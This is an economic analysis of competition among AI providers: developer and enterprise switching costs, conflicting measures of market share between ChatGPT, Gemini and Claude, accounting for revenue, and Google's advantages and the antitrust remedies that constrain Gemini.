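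*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on what developers do. It combines usage figures from OpenRouter's website with records of individual firms' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. (Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.) On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models there in December handled about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

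Azure's customers seem much more settled on a single model. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half two years later, but most of these customers still sent over 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were trying out other models rather than dividing their work among them. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models was often still buying from one developer.

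Neither group represents the whole market. Developers who choose a routing service are mostly young companies that want the option to switch, while Azure's customers include more established firms that picked a cloud with few alternatives to OpenAI. The market's willingness to switch probably lies between the two. Azure's customers should count for more by volume, since Azure processed about as much text in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in almost the entire year.

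Some of the rapid turnover on OpenRouter was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Many developers kept using 3.7 after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. They may have preferred Claude's way of working, or already spent weeks learning how to get good results from it.

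Rewriting a request for another provider's model takes minutes, but testing whether the product still works takes much longer. A prompt that gets reliable answers from one model may get worse answers from another, and an agent that makes 50 decisions in a row could behave differently at any of them. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a month on a model and a rival offers equal quality for 20% less, a saving of $10,000 a month. If testing and adjusting the product would cost $40,000, the switch would pay for itself in four months. A firm that expects a better model in three months may as well wait, because it might switch again before recovering that cost.

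But the firm would have to do much of this work even if it stayed, because its current supplier keeps replacing its models. If preparing for the supplier's next model costs $25,000, the switching cost is only the remaining $15,000, and the move pays for itself in six weeks. Frequent releases therefore give developers regular opportunities to leave cheaply.

Xu and colleagues treat experience with one family of models as the source of lock-in. When that experience is valuable enough, the model's developer charges a low fee at first so that its customer will use the model heavily, learn its quirks and stay when a competitor arrives. Klemperer's introductory bargain works the same way, except that paperwork rather than know-how makes switching difficult. The developer finds it harder to keep a customer that can apply what it has learned to the competitor's model.

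Developers don't switch providers instantly, even when they have nothing to relearn. Several hosting companies often run the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut by one host raises its usage by only about 1.1%. The response would be far larger if buyers always moved to the cheapest host of an identical model. The estimate comes from daily price changes, and most customers presumably don't check prices every day. It also covers only changes of host, so it doesn't measure how many developers would leave OpenAI or Anthropic after a lasting price rise.

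### Large companies

Surveys of businesses give a very different picture from the Azure data. For *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed the mailing list of a Harvard institute in May 2025 and received 323 usable responses, many from senior managers. Among organisations that answered the question about models, 80% used products based on more than one model, and 38% used products based on four or more. The share using more than one ranged from 69% in manufacturing to 91% in technology. Asoni and colleagues conclude that companies remember being locked in by earlier suppliers and are deliberately spreading their risk.

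Only 0.5% of the people invited replied, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most. Some of the researchers had also advised Microsoft and other technology firms on competition cases, and Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after collecting the data. The meaning of "use" is a bigger problem, because an organisation counts as using several models even if its marketing department has a few Claude accounts and everyone else works in ChatGPT.

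Andreessen Horowitz found a similar pattern in a survey of large companies' technology chiefs. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 81% of the companies had three or more families of models in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Testing a model commits a company to very little, so most of the spending could still go to one supplier. The firm's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* explains that the survey excluded AI coding start-ups, so the results don't cover some of the heaviest buyers.

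A second supplier can hold down the price even if it does little of the work. Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees to use an assistant, or $1.8 million a year. Replacing it would cost $1.2 million: $200,000 for a security review, $500,000 to connect the new assistant to the company's data and $500,000 of staff time for training. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier could therefore charge up to $400,000 a year extra, or 22%. If the company has already approved a second assistant and its staff know how to use it, switching would cost only the $500,000 for data connections, and the current supplier could add at most about 9%.

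Large buyers are also better placed than consumers to secure good terms before they are locked in. They negotiate prices individually, so a rival can offer to pay their switching costs without cutting its price for anyone else. They can also ask for limits on future price increases before they sign, which is the kind of commitment that locked-in customers lack in Klemperer's analysis.

Security approval may be the slowest part of changing AI suppliers. A company's lawyers and security staff have to establish where its data will go, who can read it and whether the supplier may train on it. In the survey by Asoni and colleagues, 40% of respondents to a question about obstacles to using AI named data privacy and security. A company that struggled to approve its first supplier will be reluctant to go through approval again, particularly in banking or medicine.

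Companies used to have to connect their data to each AI assistant separately. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and its main competitors later adopted, lets several assistants use the same connection to a database or document store. A company still has to decide which data each assistant may access and check that those limits work.

Cloud contracts can tie a company down more firmly than its choice of model. Companies often commit to spending a set amount with one cloud provider over several years in return for a discount, and they can usually count models bought through that provider towards the commitment. A model unavailable there has to be good enough to justify spending outside the commitment. About half the organisations that told Asoni and colleagues about their cloud arrangements used a single cloud provider, whereas only a fifth relied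 on a single model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now all sell Claude through their clouds, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models. A Microsoft cloud customer can switch from GPT to Claude under the same contract, with its data in the same place. In that case the cloud company, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, can charge more because the customer is reluctant to leave. Google, however, sells Gemini only through its own services.

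### Whether agents will make leaving harder or easier

An AI agent that has worked in a company for a year has learned a lot about it, perhaps including which customers pay late, which reports the finance director reads and which database should not be changed. A new agent would have to learn this again and would make mistakes in the meantime. As agents take on longer jobs, replacing one could resemble replacing an experienced employee, which would be a much larger switching cost than any a chatbot creates.

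Agents can also do the work of switching a customer to a new provider. The new provider's agent could read the old prompts, rewrite the connections, run thousands of past tasks through both systems and list the differences. Companies that sell agents have a strong incentive to offer this service free, just as banks offer to transfer a new customer's regular payments.

Agents' accumulated knowledge could raise the cost of switching providers while automation lowers it, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose accumulated knowledge raises the cost of replacing a system from $20,000 to $200,000. If automation removes 90% of that cost, the customer still pays $20,000 to leave. If automation removes only half, the customer pays $100,000, and the supplier has much more room to raise its price.

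If an agent keeps its notes in the customer's own files, a new agent can read them immediately, but if the notes are on the provider's servers in a form that only its models can use, the customer may have to start again. Providers have an incentive to keep the notes in a form that rivals can't use. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit. A large customer can insist on keeping the records when it signs the contract, but a consumer has to accept whatever export option the app provides.

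Checking the new agent will be harder to automate than moving the data. A company that changes the agent running its payroll will probably want to run the old and new agents in parallel for a month or two and have someone investigate whenever their results differ. It could use a third provider's model to compare the results, but it would still need someone to decide which of two plausible answers was right. The cost of checking grows with the harm a mistake could do, so agents are most likely to create strong lock-in where companies trust them with the most important work.

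## What user share measures

Switching costs are worth most to the company with the most customers, but which AI company that is depends on what one counts. Far more people use ChatGPT than any other assistant. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic, whose assistant Claude ranks third by users, reported much more revenue than OpenAI. At least six measures go by the name of market share:

| Measure | What it counts | Leader in 2026 |
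|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | People who used the product at least once in a month | ChatGPT |
| Weekly users | People who used it at least once in a week | ChatGPT |
| Time spent | Minutes in the app or on the website | ChatGPT |
| Paying customers | People with a subscription | ChatGPT |
| Tokens processed | Text that the models read and write | Depends on the marketplace |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Anthropic, ahead of OpenAI |

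Monopoly returns have to come from revenue, so the other five measures matter only as far as they predict revenue. So far they have predicted it poorly.

### Monthly users

The most widely quoted shares come from Sensor Tower. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that, at the end of May 2026, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the world's assistant users, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. None of the others, including Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI, reached 5%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Sensor Tower's own summary, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), says ChatGPT's share first fell below half in March.

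Sensor Tower counts unique users across apps and websites, so someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop counts once. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini probably counts twice. Dividing each assistant's monthly users by its share gives the total that Sensor Tower must have used:

- ChatGPT: 1.1 billion / 0.464 = 2.37 billion
- Gemini: 662 million / 0.277 = 2.39 billion
- Claude: 245 million / 0.103 = 2.38 billion

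This total of about 2.4 billion is most likely the sum of every assistant's users, because the shares add up to 100%.

Counting people once for each assistant they use can make the leader's share fall even when none of its users leave. Suppose 70 people use assistant A and 30 use assistant B. If 30 of A's users start using B as well, A still has 70 users and B now has 60. The combined count rises from 100 to 130, and A's share drops from 70% to 54%.

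The size of this effect depends on how many people use more than one assistant. Apptopia's figures for American apps imply that each user has about 1.17 assistants on average. If that held worldwide, the 2.4 billion would represent about 2 billion people, and ChatGPT would reach 54% of them. The overlap is probably larger, because Apptopia left out apps that people opened fewer than five times a month. At 1.5 assistants per person, ChatGPT would reach 69%. So more than half of all assistant users may well have still been using ChatGPT after its share fell below half.

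OpenAI's reported audience also grew, from 900 million weekly users in February, according to The American Bazaar, to 1.2 billion in September. But rivals grew faster. Gemini grew partly because Google builds it into Android, and Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

Outside estimates can also differ from a company's own count. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Alphabet had announced 750 million monthly users for Gemini, well above Sensor Tower's figure for May. Replacing Sensor Tower's Gemini figure with Alphabet's would raise Gemini's share to about 30% and lower ChatGPT's to about 45%.

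### The concentration index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. For the three leading assistants it gives

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026

The remaining 15.6% of users belong to assistants with less than 5% each, which together can add at most about 75 points. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A score of 3,026 is equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized firms sharing the market.

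The guidelines use the index to identify suspect mergers. If Google bought Anthropic, the index would rise by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or 571 points. In a market this concentrated, the guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. They don't treat a high index alone as proof that a company can overcharge.

Whether concentration leads to high prices depends on how the firms compete. If each firm chooses how much to supply and their products are identical, economic theory gives a simple formula:

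average Lerner index = (HHI / 10,000) / *e*

Here *e* is the elasticity of demand for the whole market, and the average gives larger firms more weight. With an HHI of 3,026 and an elasticity of 1.5, the index is 0.2, so prices are about 25% above marginal cost. But if the firms undercut each other down to marginal cost, as in Bertrand competition, the index is zero even with the same market shares.

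User shares are also a poor guide to pricing power, since most of these users pay nothing. And an index for the whole market could miss market power in one part of it. Anthropic has only a tenth of assistant users, but if programmers strongly preferred Claude, Anthropic could charge them well above cost.

### Weekly users against monthly users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users on September 29. A month later, Alphabet announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The gap in weekly users was probably wider than 200 million, because Gemini's monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

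Companies prefer to publish whichever of the two numbers makes them look better, but the numbers are not comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count and in only about one weekly count out of four. If 60 million people use an assistant every day and another 40 million use it once a month, it has 100 million monthly users but only about 70 million weekly ones.

The figures put a lower limit on OpenAI's lead. A product can't have more weekly users than monthly users, so Gemini had at most about 1 billion weekly users when it passed its milestone, and OpenAI had at least 1.2 billion monthly users. OpenAI therefore led by at least roughly 200 million users on either measure. The weekly gap could be far larger if many people open Gemini only occasionally.

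### Time and depth of use

ChatGPT's lead is larger in time than in users. Its users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, according to Huang. Multiplying these averages by the monthly user counts gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend with the three assistants, though only 55% of their combined users. (This is a rough estimate, because people may spend different amounts of time in apps and on websites.)

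Claude drops out of the top three when Sensor Tower measures only time spent in apps. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of that time in the first quarter of 2026, even though DeepSeek had less than 5% of users in May. This partly reflects where people use each product. Sensor Tower (2026) attributes Claude's growth to a strong presence on the web, and its totals suggest that an app-only ranking leaves out more than half of the time people spend on generative AI. People spent about 23 billion hours on generative-AI websites in the first quarter, compared with about 18 billion hours a quarter in apps, based on Sensor Tower's projection of 36 billion for the first half of the year.

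Even ChatGPT's 215 minutes a month come to about seven minutes a day. Evans calls its use "a mile wide but an inch deep". As of February 2026, most of its users did not use it daily. Even among American teenagers, those who used it at most a few times a week outnumbered those who used it several times a day. Evans's message counts for 2025 also suggest light use, though they include people who joined late in the year.

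Most people may also use a product much less than the average suggests. If four-fifths of ChatGPT's users spent 30 minutes a month with it, the other fifth would have to spend almost 16 hours each for the average to reach 215 minutes, and would account for 89% of the total time. A rival could then take much of ChatGPT's most valuable use by attracting a small minority of its users.

OpenAI attributes light use to a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects that the product doesn't yet suit most people's needs, and doubts that a better model will help someone who can't think of anything to ask. Users are spending more time with rival products. Claude's monthly average rose by 40 minutes to 120, and Gemini's by 14 minutes to 100. But most of ChatGPT's audience could probably do without it for a week, so a large price rise would be hard to impose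 on them.

### Paying customers and tokens

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is about 8% of its weekly users. Sensor Tower found that 13% of Claude's users pay, the highest rate of any assistant, though that figure may apply only to the United States. If the same rate held worldwide, Claude would have about 32 million paying users, less than a third of OpenAI's total.

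Around 90% of OpenAI's users have no subscription, and they currently provide about 2% of its revenue. In August, OpenAI's advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year, according to Landymore, or about 90 cents for each of the roughly 1.1 billion users without a subscription. Advertising was only six months old then and growing quickly, so it may become much more important.

Subscriptions bought through apps are also a small part of the business, so companies that track apps can see who uses an assistant but miss most of the revenue. Sensor Tower expected people to spend just over $4 billion inside all AI apps in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in those six months, from subscriptions and from customers who pay by usage.

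Tokens come closer than user counts to measuring what these business customers buy, because a casual user and the owner of a coding agent each count as one user. Suppose a casual user asks three questions a day and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 90,000 tokens a month. A coding agent that handles five million tokens on each of 20 working days uses 100 million a month, about as much as 1,100 casual users. At $3 per million tokens, the agent's owner pays $300 a month, while the casual user's questions would cost 27 cents.

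Nobody publishes a complete industry-wide count of tokens. In the 2025 data from Demirer and colleagues, different providers lead on OpenRouter and Azure. Token prices also vary greatly, so a provider of cheap models could process the most text and still earn little.

### Revenue, gross and net

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to an amended November filing reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion. Anthropic therefore had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue, though Claude had only 18% of the combined users of Claude and ChatGPT in May.

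Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within a year. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion and OpenAI's was about $3.8 billion, judging by 凤凰网's report that OpenAI's then grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's share of the combined total fell from about 74% to 37% in 12 months, much faster than any change in the user figures. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's huge audience protects its revenue.

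Anthropic's revenue has since stopped growing faster than OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew slightly more slowly than OpenAI's between the second and third quarters, and attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, agents and "aggressive price cuts".

Part of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting. The cloud companies that resell its models keep a portion of what customers pay. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense (gross reporting). OpenAI records only its own portion of certain partner sales (net reporting). American accounting rules permit both methods, depending on which company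 controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

The choice changes revenue but leaves profit alone. Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100 and computing costs $50:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut | $20 | – |
| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The same difference explains how OpenAI's annualized revenue seemed to shrink from $70 billion in September to $50 billion in October. Investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, according to Mills, so the higher figure included partner sales in full. (Even $50 billion is more than four times the third quarter's revenue, presumably because OpenAI scaled up its most recent and best month.)

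Counting partner sales in full raised OpenAI's annualized revenue by 40%. If it raises third-quarter revenue by the same percentage, that revenue becomes $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead falls from 70% to 21%. This correction is rough, since the increase for the whole quarter might be larger or smaller, but it would have to be about 70% to erase the lead.

Google is missing from this comparison because Alphabet doesn't publish Gemini's revenue separately. Alphabet reports some of it as cloud sales and some as subscriptions. If the Gemini assistant mainly keeps people from leaving Google Search, much of its value will appear as advertising revenue that Google would otherwise have lost.

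## Competition from Google and other large technology firms

Google may not need to earn much from Gemini directly. It can put the assistant into products that billions of people already use, run it on chips it designs, fund it from search profits and recover the cost through advertising. OpenAI has to earn its return from AI alone. If Google is willing to forgo profit on AI, it can keep prices too low for OpenAI to make a profit, even where ChatGPT is more popular.

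### How Google limits a rival's price

Many people use Gemini without choosing it. Google Search now includes AI Overviews, written summaries above the results, and AI Mode, which answers follow-up questions like a chatbot. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes both as merging with ordinary search into one product. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Google's chief executive told investors that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users within nine months of its worldwide release. Google also builds Gemini into the Chrome browser, Android phones and Workspace, its email and office software.

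Google can also add AI to a bill that people already pay. Alphabet reported 350 million paid subscriptions, mainly for YouTube and the storage service Google One, in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). In a strategy memo that came out in the search case, OpenAI's managers described an "OS war" (a battle over operating systems) and worried that Apple, Google and Microsoft could block ChatGPT or push their own assistants, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI faces an ‘increasingly fragile moat,’ JPMorgan says*.

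Suppose someone values ChatGPT at $25 a month and Gemini at $18. If Gemini is free, OpenAI can charge this person at most $7, because at any higher price Gemini is the better deal. If Google charged $18 or more, OpenAI could charge up to $25. Google sells subscriptions to its better models, so how much Gemini limits OpenAI's prices depends on how many people find the free version good enough.

Google can also afford to keep this up. Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That operating income was almost four times OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter.

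Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and so avoids much of the margin that Nvidia earns from other AI companies. If computing makes up 60% of the cost of an answer and Google gets it 30% cheaper, an answer that costs a competitor $1 costs Google 82 cents. At a price of 90 cents, only Google would make money. Google's actual saving is unknown. Pichai reported in July that an AI Mode answer cost less than at any time since launch, but he gave no figure. Google also pays other firms to help design TPUs and to manufacture them, and it still buys Nvidia chips for its cloud customers.

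Google has begun to share this advantage by putting TPUs into customers' own data centres, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Google earns money from its competitors' growth through such sales, but also gives those competitors an alternative to Nvidia.

Google has a reason to price AI low because doing so could protect its profit from search advertising. Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year. At the 40% margin that the CMA found for Google Services as a whole (search's own was higher), that is about $101 billion of annual profit. If giving Gemini away cost $10 billion a year, preventing the loss of a tenth of that profit would cover the cost, even if Gemini itself earned nothing.

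American competition law probably wouldn't stop this. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, anyone who sues over a low price has had to show that the price is below cost and that the seller is likely to recover its losses later. Free services funded by advertising are hard to challenge under that test.

### From "code red" to Siri

Google was far behind OpenAI at the start of 2025. According to Judge Mehta's remedies ruling in the search case, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. Google estimated that on one day in March 2025, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries and the Gemini app received 140 million.

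Competing AI models became similar in quality before their audiences became similar in size. By July 2025, JPMorgan analysts considered OpenAI's technical lead an "increasingly fragile moat". They noted that OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after a Gemini model overtook it in user rankings (Lichtenberg). Such a large cut is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having much market power.

On November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3 and put it into AI Mode the same day. Pichai later called it "a major milestone" in the *Q4 earnings call*. In early December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. Google's managers had declared their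 own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI released a better model within two weeks and began showing advertisements in February, so the emergency did not delay it much. But OpenAI postponed a new source of revenue to keep its users, which a company with a secure monopoly would have little need to do.

On January 12, 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The models would power a more personal version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, among other features. Apple had concluded after "careful evaluation" that Google offered the most capable foundation. Apple kept ChatGPT as an option in Siri, where it had been available since late 2024, but OpenAI had lost the larger role to Google.

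The agreement has limited value to Google because Apple keeps the customers and can change suppliers when the contract ends. iPhone owners will be talking to Siri, on Apple's devices and private servers. Bloomberg had reported in November that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for the technology. Google, by comparison, paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, so access to Apple's customers evidently costs far more than a frontier model does.

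### The Netscape comparison

Evans notes that many people compare ChatGPT to Netscape, whose Navigator was the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and overtook Navigator within a few years. Browsers were hard to tell apart, and Evans sees the same problem in chatbots, each of which is "just an input box and an output box". When products are alike, competition shifts to brand and distribution, where Google and Meta are strong.

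The comparison is sound in some respects. Microsoft feared that programs would come to run in the browser instead of on Windows, and Google has reason to fear that people will ask ChatGPT instead of searching. Both companies had a very profitable older product to protect, so each had a reason to give away its own browser or chatbot.

But Microsoft controlled almost every personal computer, while Google does not control the iPhone. Anyone can install ChatGPT in seconds, whereas downloading Navigator over a telephone line could take an hour. ChatGPT is also a much bigger business than Netscape ever was. And because every AI answer costs something to produce, giving AI away as widely as Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer would be expensive even for Google.

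Microsoft's Copilot is the best evidence that distribution alone is not enough to win users. It comes with Windows and appears throughout Microsoft's office software, yet it has less than 5% of assistant users. In January 2026, Microsoft announced 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of its more than 450 million office subscriptions. Google's Gemini has done far better with similar advantages, which suggests that people adopt a preinstalled assistant only if it is roughly as good as the one they would otherwise choose. Gemini has met that standard since the release of Gemini 3.

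ChatGPT has kept growing anyway, whereas Navigator stopped growing once Internet Explorer caught up. Evans points out that Microsoft's victory in the browser war turned out not to matter, because other companies created the valuable products and made the money. Internet Explorer was free, and it was valuable to Microsoft because it protected Windows. If AI assistants follow the same pattern, ChatGPT could keep most of its users without earning a monopoly return, and Gemini wouldn't earn one either.

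### Advertising and investors

Unlike Microsoft's strategy, Google's puts its existing revenue at risk, because an AI answer may replace a page of advertisements. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. One portfolio manager cited fears of "AI cannibalizing the franchise".

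*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%. Together these imply 12% growth in revenue from paid clicks (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12). Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price again rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by about 12–13% in the first half of the year. The price kept rising at about the same rate, so the whole slowdown comes from slower growth in clicks.

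Yet Pichai told investors that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years (Xinhua). If query growth is speeding up while paid-click growth slows, Google is getting fewer paid clicks per query than it would have on the earlier trend. *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026) also lists AI Mode's lower earnings among the disappointments in the results. This does not prove cannibalisation, because many of the extra queries may be ones that nobody would have typed into a search box before and that never carried ads. The paid-click count also includes clicks in Gmail, Maps and the Play app store.

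Even if AI answers earn less, Google may be right to offer them. Suppose a query earns 10 cents with ordinary results and 4 cents with an AI answer. If half of the people asking would otherwise go to ChatGPT, ordinary results still earn 5 cents per original query, and Google should keep them. If 70% would go, ordinary results earn only 3 cents, less than the AI answer. Google can make this choice separately for each kind of query. Commercial queries bring in most of the advertising money, and Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots had not yet taken them away from search engines. Google's next step, agents in Search, will again arrive before Google has a way to make money from it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

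Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after it announced its third-quarter results, wiping out over $280 billion of market value. Capital spending had risen to $51.4 billion from $24 billion a year earlier, and free cash flow (the cash left after that spending) was minus $9.1 billion. Search profits alone therefore no longer pay for Google's AI, and Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June.

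The gap could widen quickly. Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and the 2027 figure averages $75 billion a quarter. If nothing else changed, spending at that rate would reduce free cash flow to about minus $33 billion a quarter, and a sum as large as June's share sale would cover the shortfall for less than eight months. But Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, and much of the new equipment is for cloud customers.

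If investors lose patience with AI spending, OpenAI will probably suffer first. Alphabet could cut its investment by a fifth and have cash to spare, whereas OpenAI needs outside money to cover its operating losses and fund its growth.

### What the search ruling does to Gemini

The most serious constraint on Google may be the antitrust remedies imposed because of its search monopoly. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta extended those remedies to Gemini to prevent Google from using its dominance in search to win the market for AI assistants. He ruled before Gemini had much market share in the United States. In the Microsoft case, an appeals court upheld the main findings against the company only in 2001, after Netscape's Navigator had already lost to Internet Explorer.

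The order covers Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app for six years. According to U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, Google may not:

- license its other apps to a phone maker on condition that the phone maker distributes one of these four
- make payments for placing one Google app depend on placing another
- make payments depend on keeping one of the four in place for more than a year
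- forbid a partner to distribute a competing search engine, browser or AI product

Google sought easier terms for Gemini, arguing that nobody had found it to have market power in AI. It wanted, for example, to be able to offer a phone maker Google Maps only if the phone maker also distributed Gemini. Judge Mehta refused in December 2025, reasoning that this would let Google repeat its illegal conduct with a new product (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He also limited default contracts to one year, rejecting Google's proposal for longer contracts with an annual right to leave, and barred any deal making a Google AI product exclusive on Apple's devices.

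Google also has to share parts of its search index and data on how people use its results with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and ads while they build their own. Mehta named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their qualification each year. Access to Google's results could make ChatGPT better at answering questions about current events, one of Google's strengths.

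The order leaves Google's own products almost untouched. Mehta refused to force the sale of Chrome, require search engine choice screens, or bar Google from favouring its own services. Google can therefore put Gemini at the top of every search page, in every copy of Chrome and in every Workspace account. The order restricts Google's contracts with other companies, which matter most on phones.

Google is also allowed to keep paying for placement, as long as the contracts aren't exclusive. Mehta feared that a ban would do severe and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that depend on the payments. Whether annual contracts open the market depends on how much a default is worth to each bidder. Suppose that being the default assistant on a phone brings in 100 million users, each worth $20 a year to Google through advertising but only $5 to OpenAI. OpenAI can bid up to $500 million,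 so Google wins by offering slightly more and keeps nearly $1.5 billion of the value. Yearly bidding would then make Google pay more for the default without displacing it.

State enforcers made a similar point to the appeals court in October 2026, arguing that without a ban on payments Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). If Google wins its own appeal against the monopoly finding, the restrictions on Gemini will presumably end too, since they have no other legal basis.

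While the appeal is pending, the two sides are also fighting over how to carry out the current order. Google has told the district court that the enforcers' demands go beyond what the court intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

A break-up of Google looks unlikely. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that another federal judge declined in 2026 to break up Google's advertising-technology business, the third failure in three attempts by American enforcers to split up large technology companies. Europe has relied more on fines. Alphabet recently paid a $5.2 billion fine over its Android contracts, less than two weeks of its operating income.

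### Google as the dominant provider

Everything that makes Google a threat to OpenAI's returns could also help Google to earn such returns itself. Its position differs from OpenAI's at every link in the chain:

| Link | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Costs favour one producer | Own chips; spreads training costs over search, cloud and office software | Rents most of its computing; spreads training costs over fewer products |
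| Technical lead lasts | Close behind the leaders in October 2026 | Shared first place in October 2026 |
| Users attract users | Search clicks show what people wanted | More conversations, but less informative ones |
| Customers cannot easily leave | Preinstalled, and connected to email and files | Keeps more of its subscribers than Gemini does |
| Users become revenue | The largest search-advertising business | Over 100 million paying users; advertising still small |
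| Revenue exceeds cost | $40.6 billion operating profit in a quarter, mostly from other products | $10.9 billion operating loss in a quarter |
| Outside finance | Large profits to reassure investors | Depends on investors' faith in future profits |

Google has a clear advantage in cost, revenue and finance, but not in technology, where the lead has changed hands repeatedly among three companies. Rijo mentions that Google's Carbon model topped one AI index in October, but Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead on Epoch AI's index. Defaults also haven't brought Google the largest audience for a stand-alone assistant.

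If Google nevertheless kept AI so cheap that OpenAI gave up, it would then have to raise its price to profit from AI directly, and companies could turn to Anthropic or run an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Google would have a better chance of profiting if assistants replaced search engines and advertising moved into their answers, because it already has the advertisers, the ad auctions and years of data on what people buy. Its search monopoly would then continue in a different form, and Gemini would be part of it even if nobody paid for a subscription.

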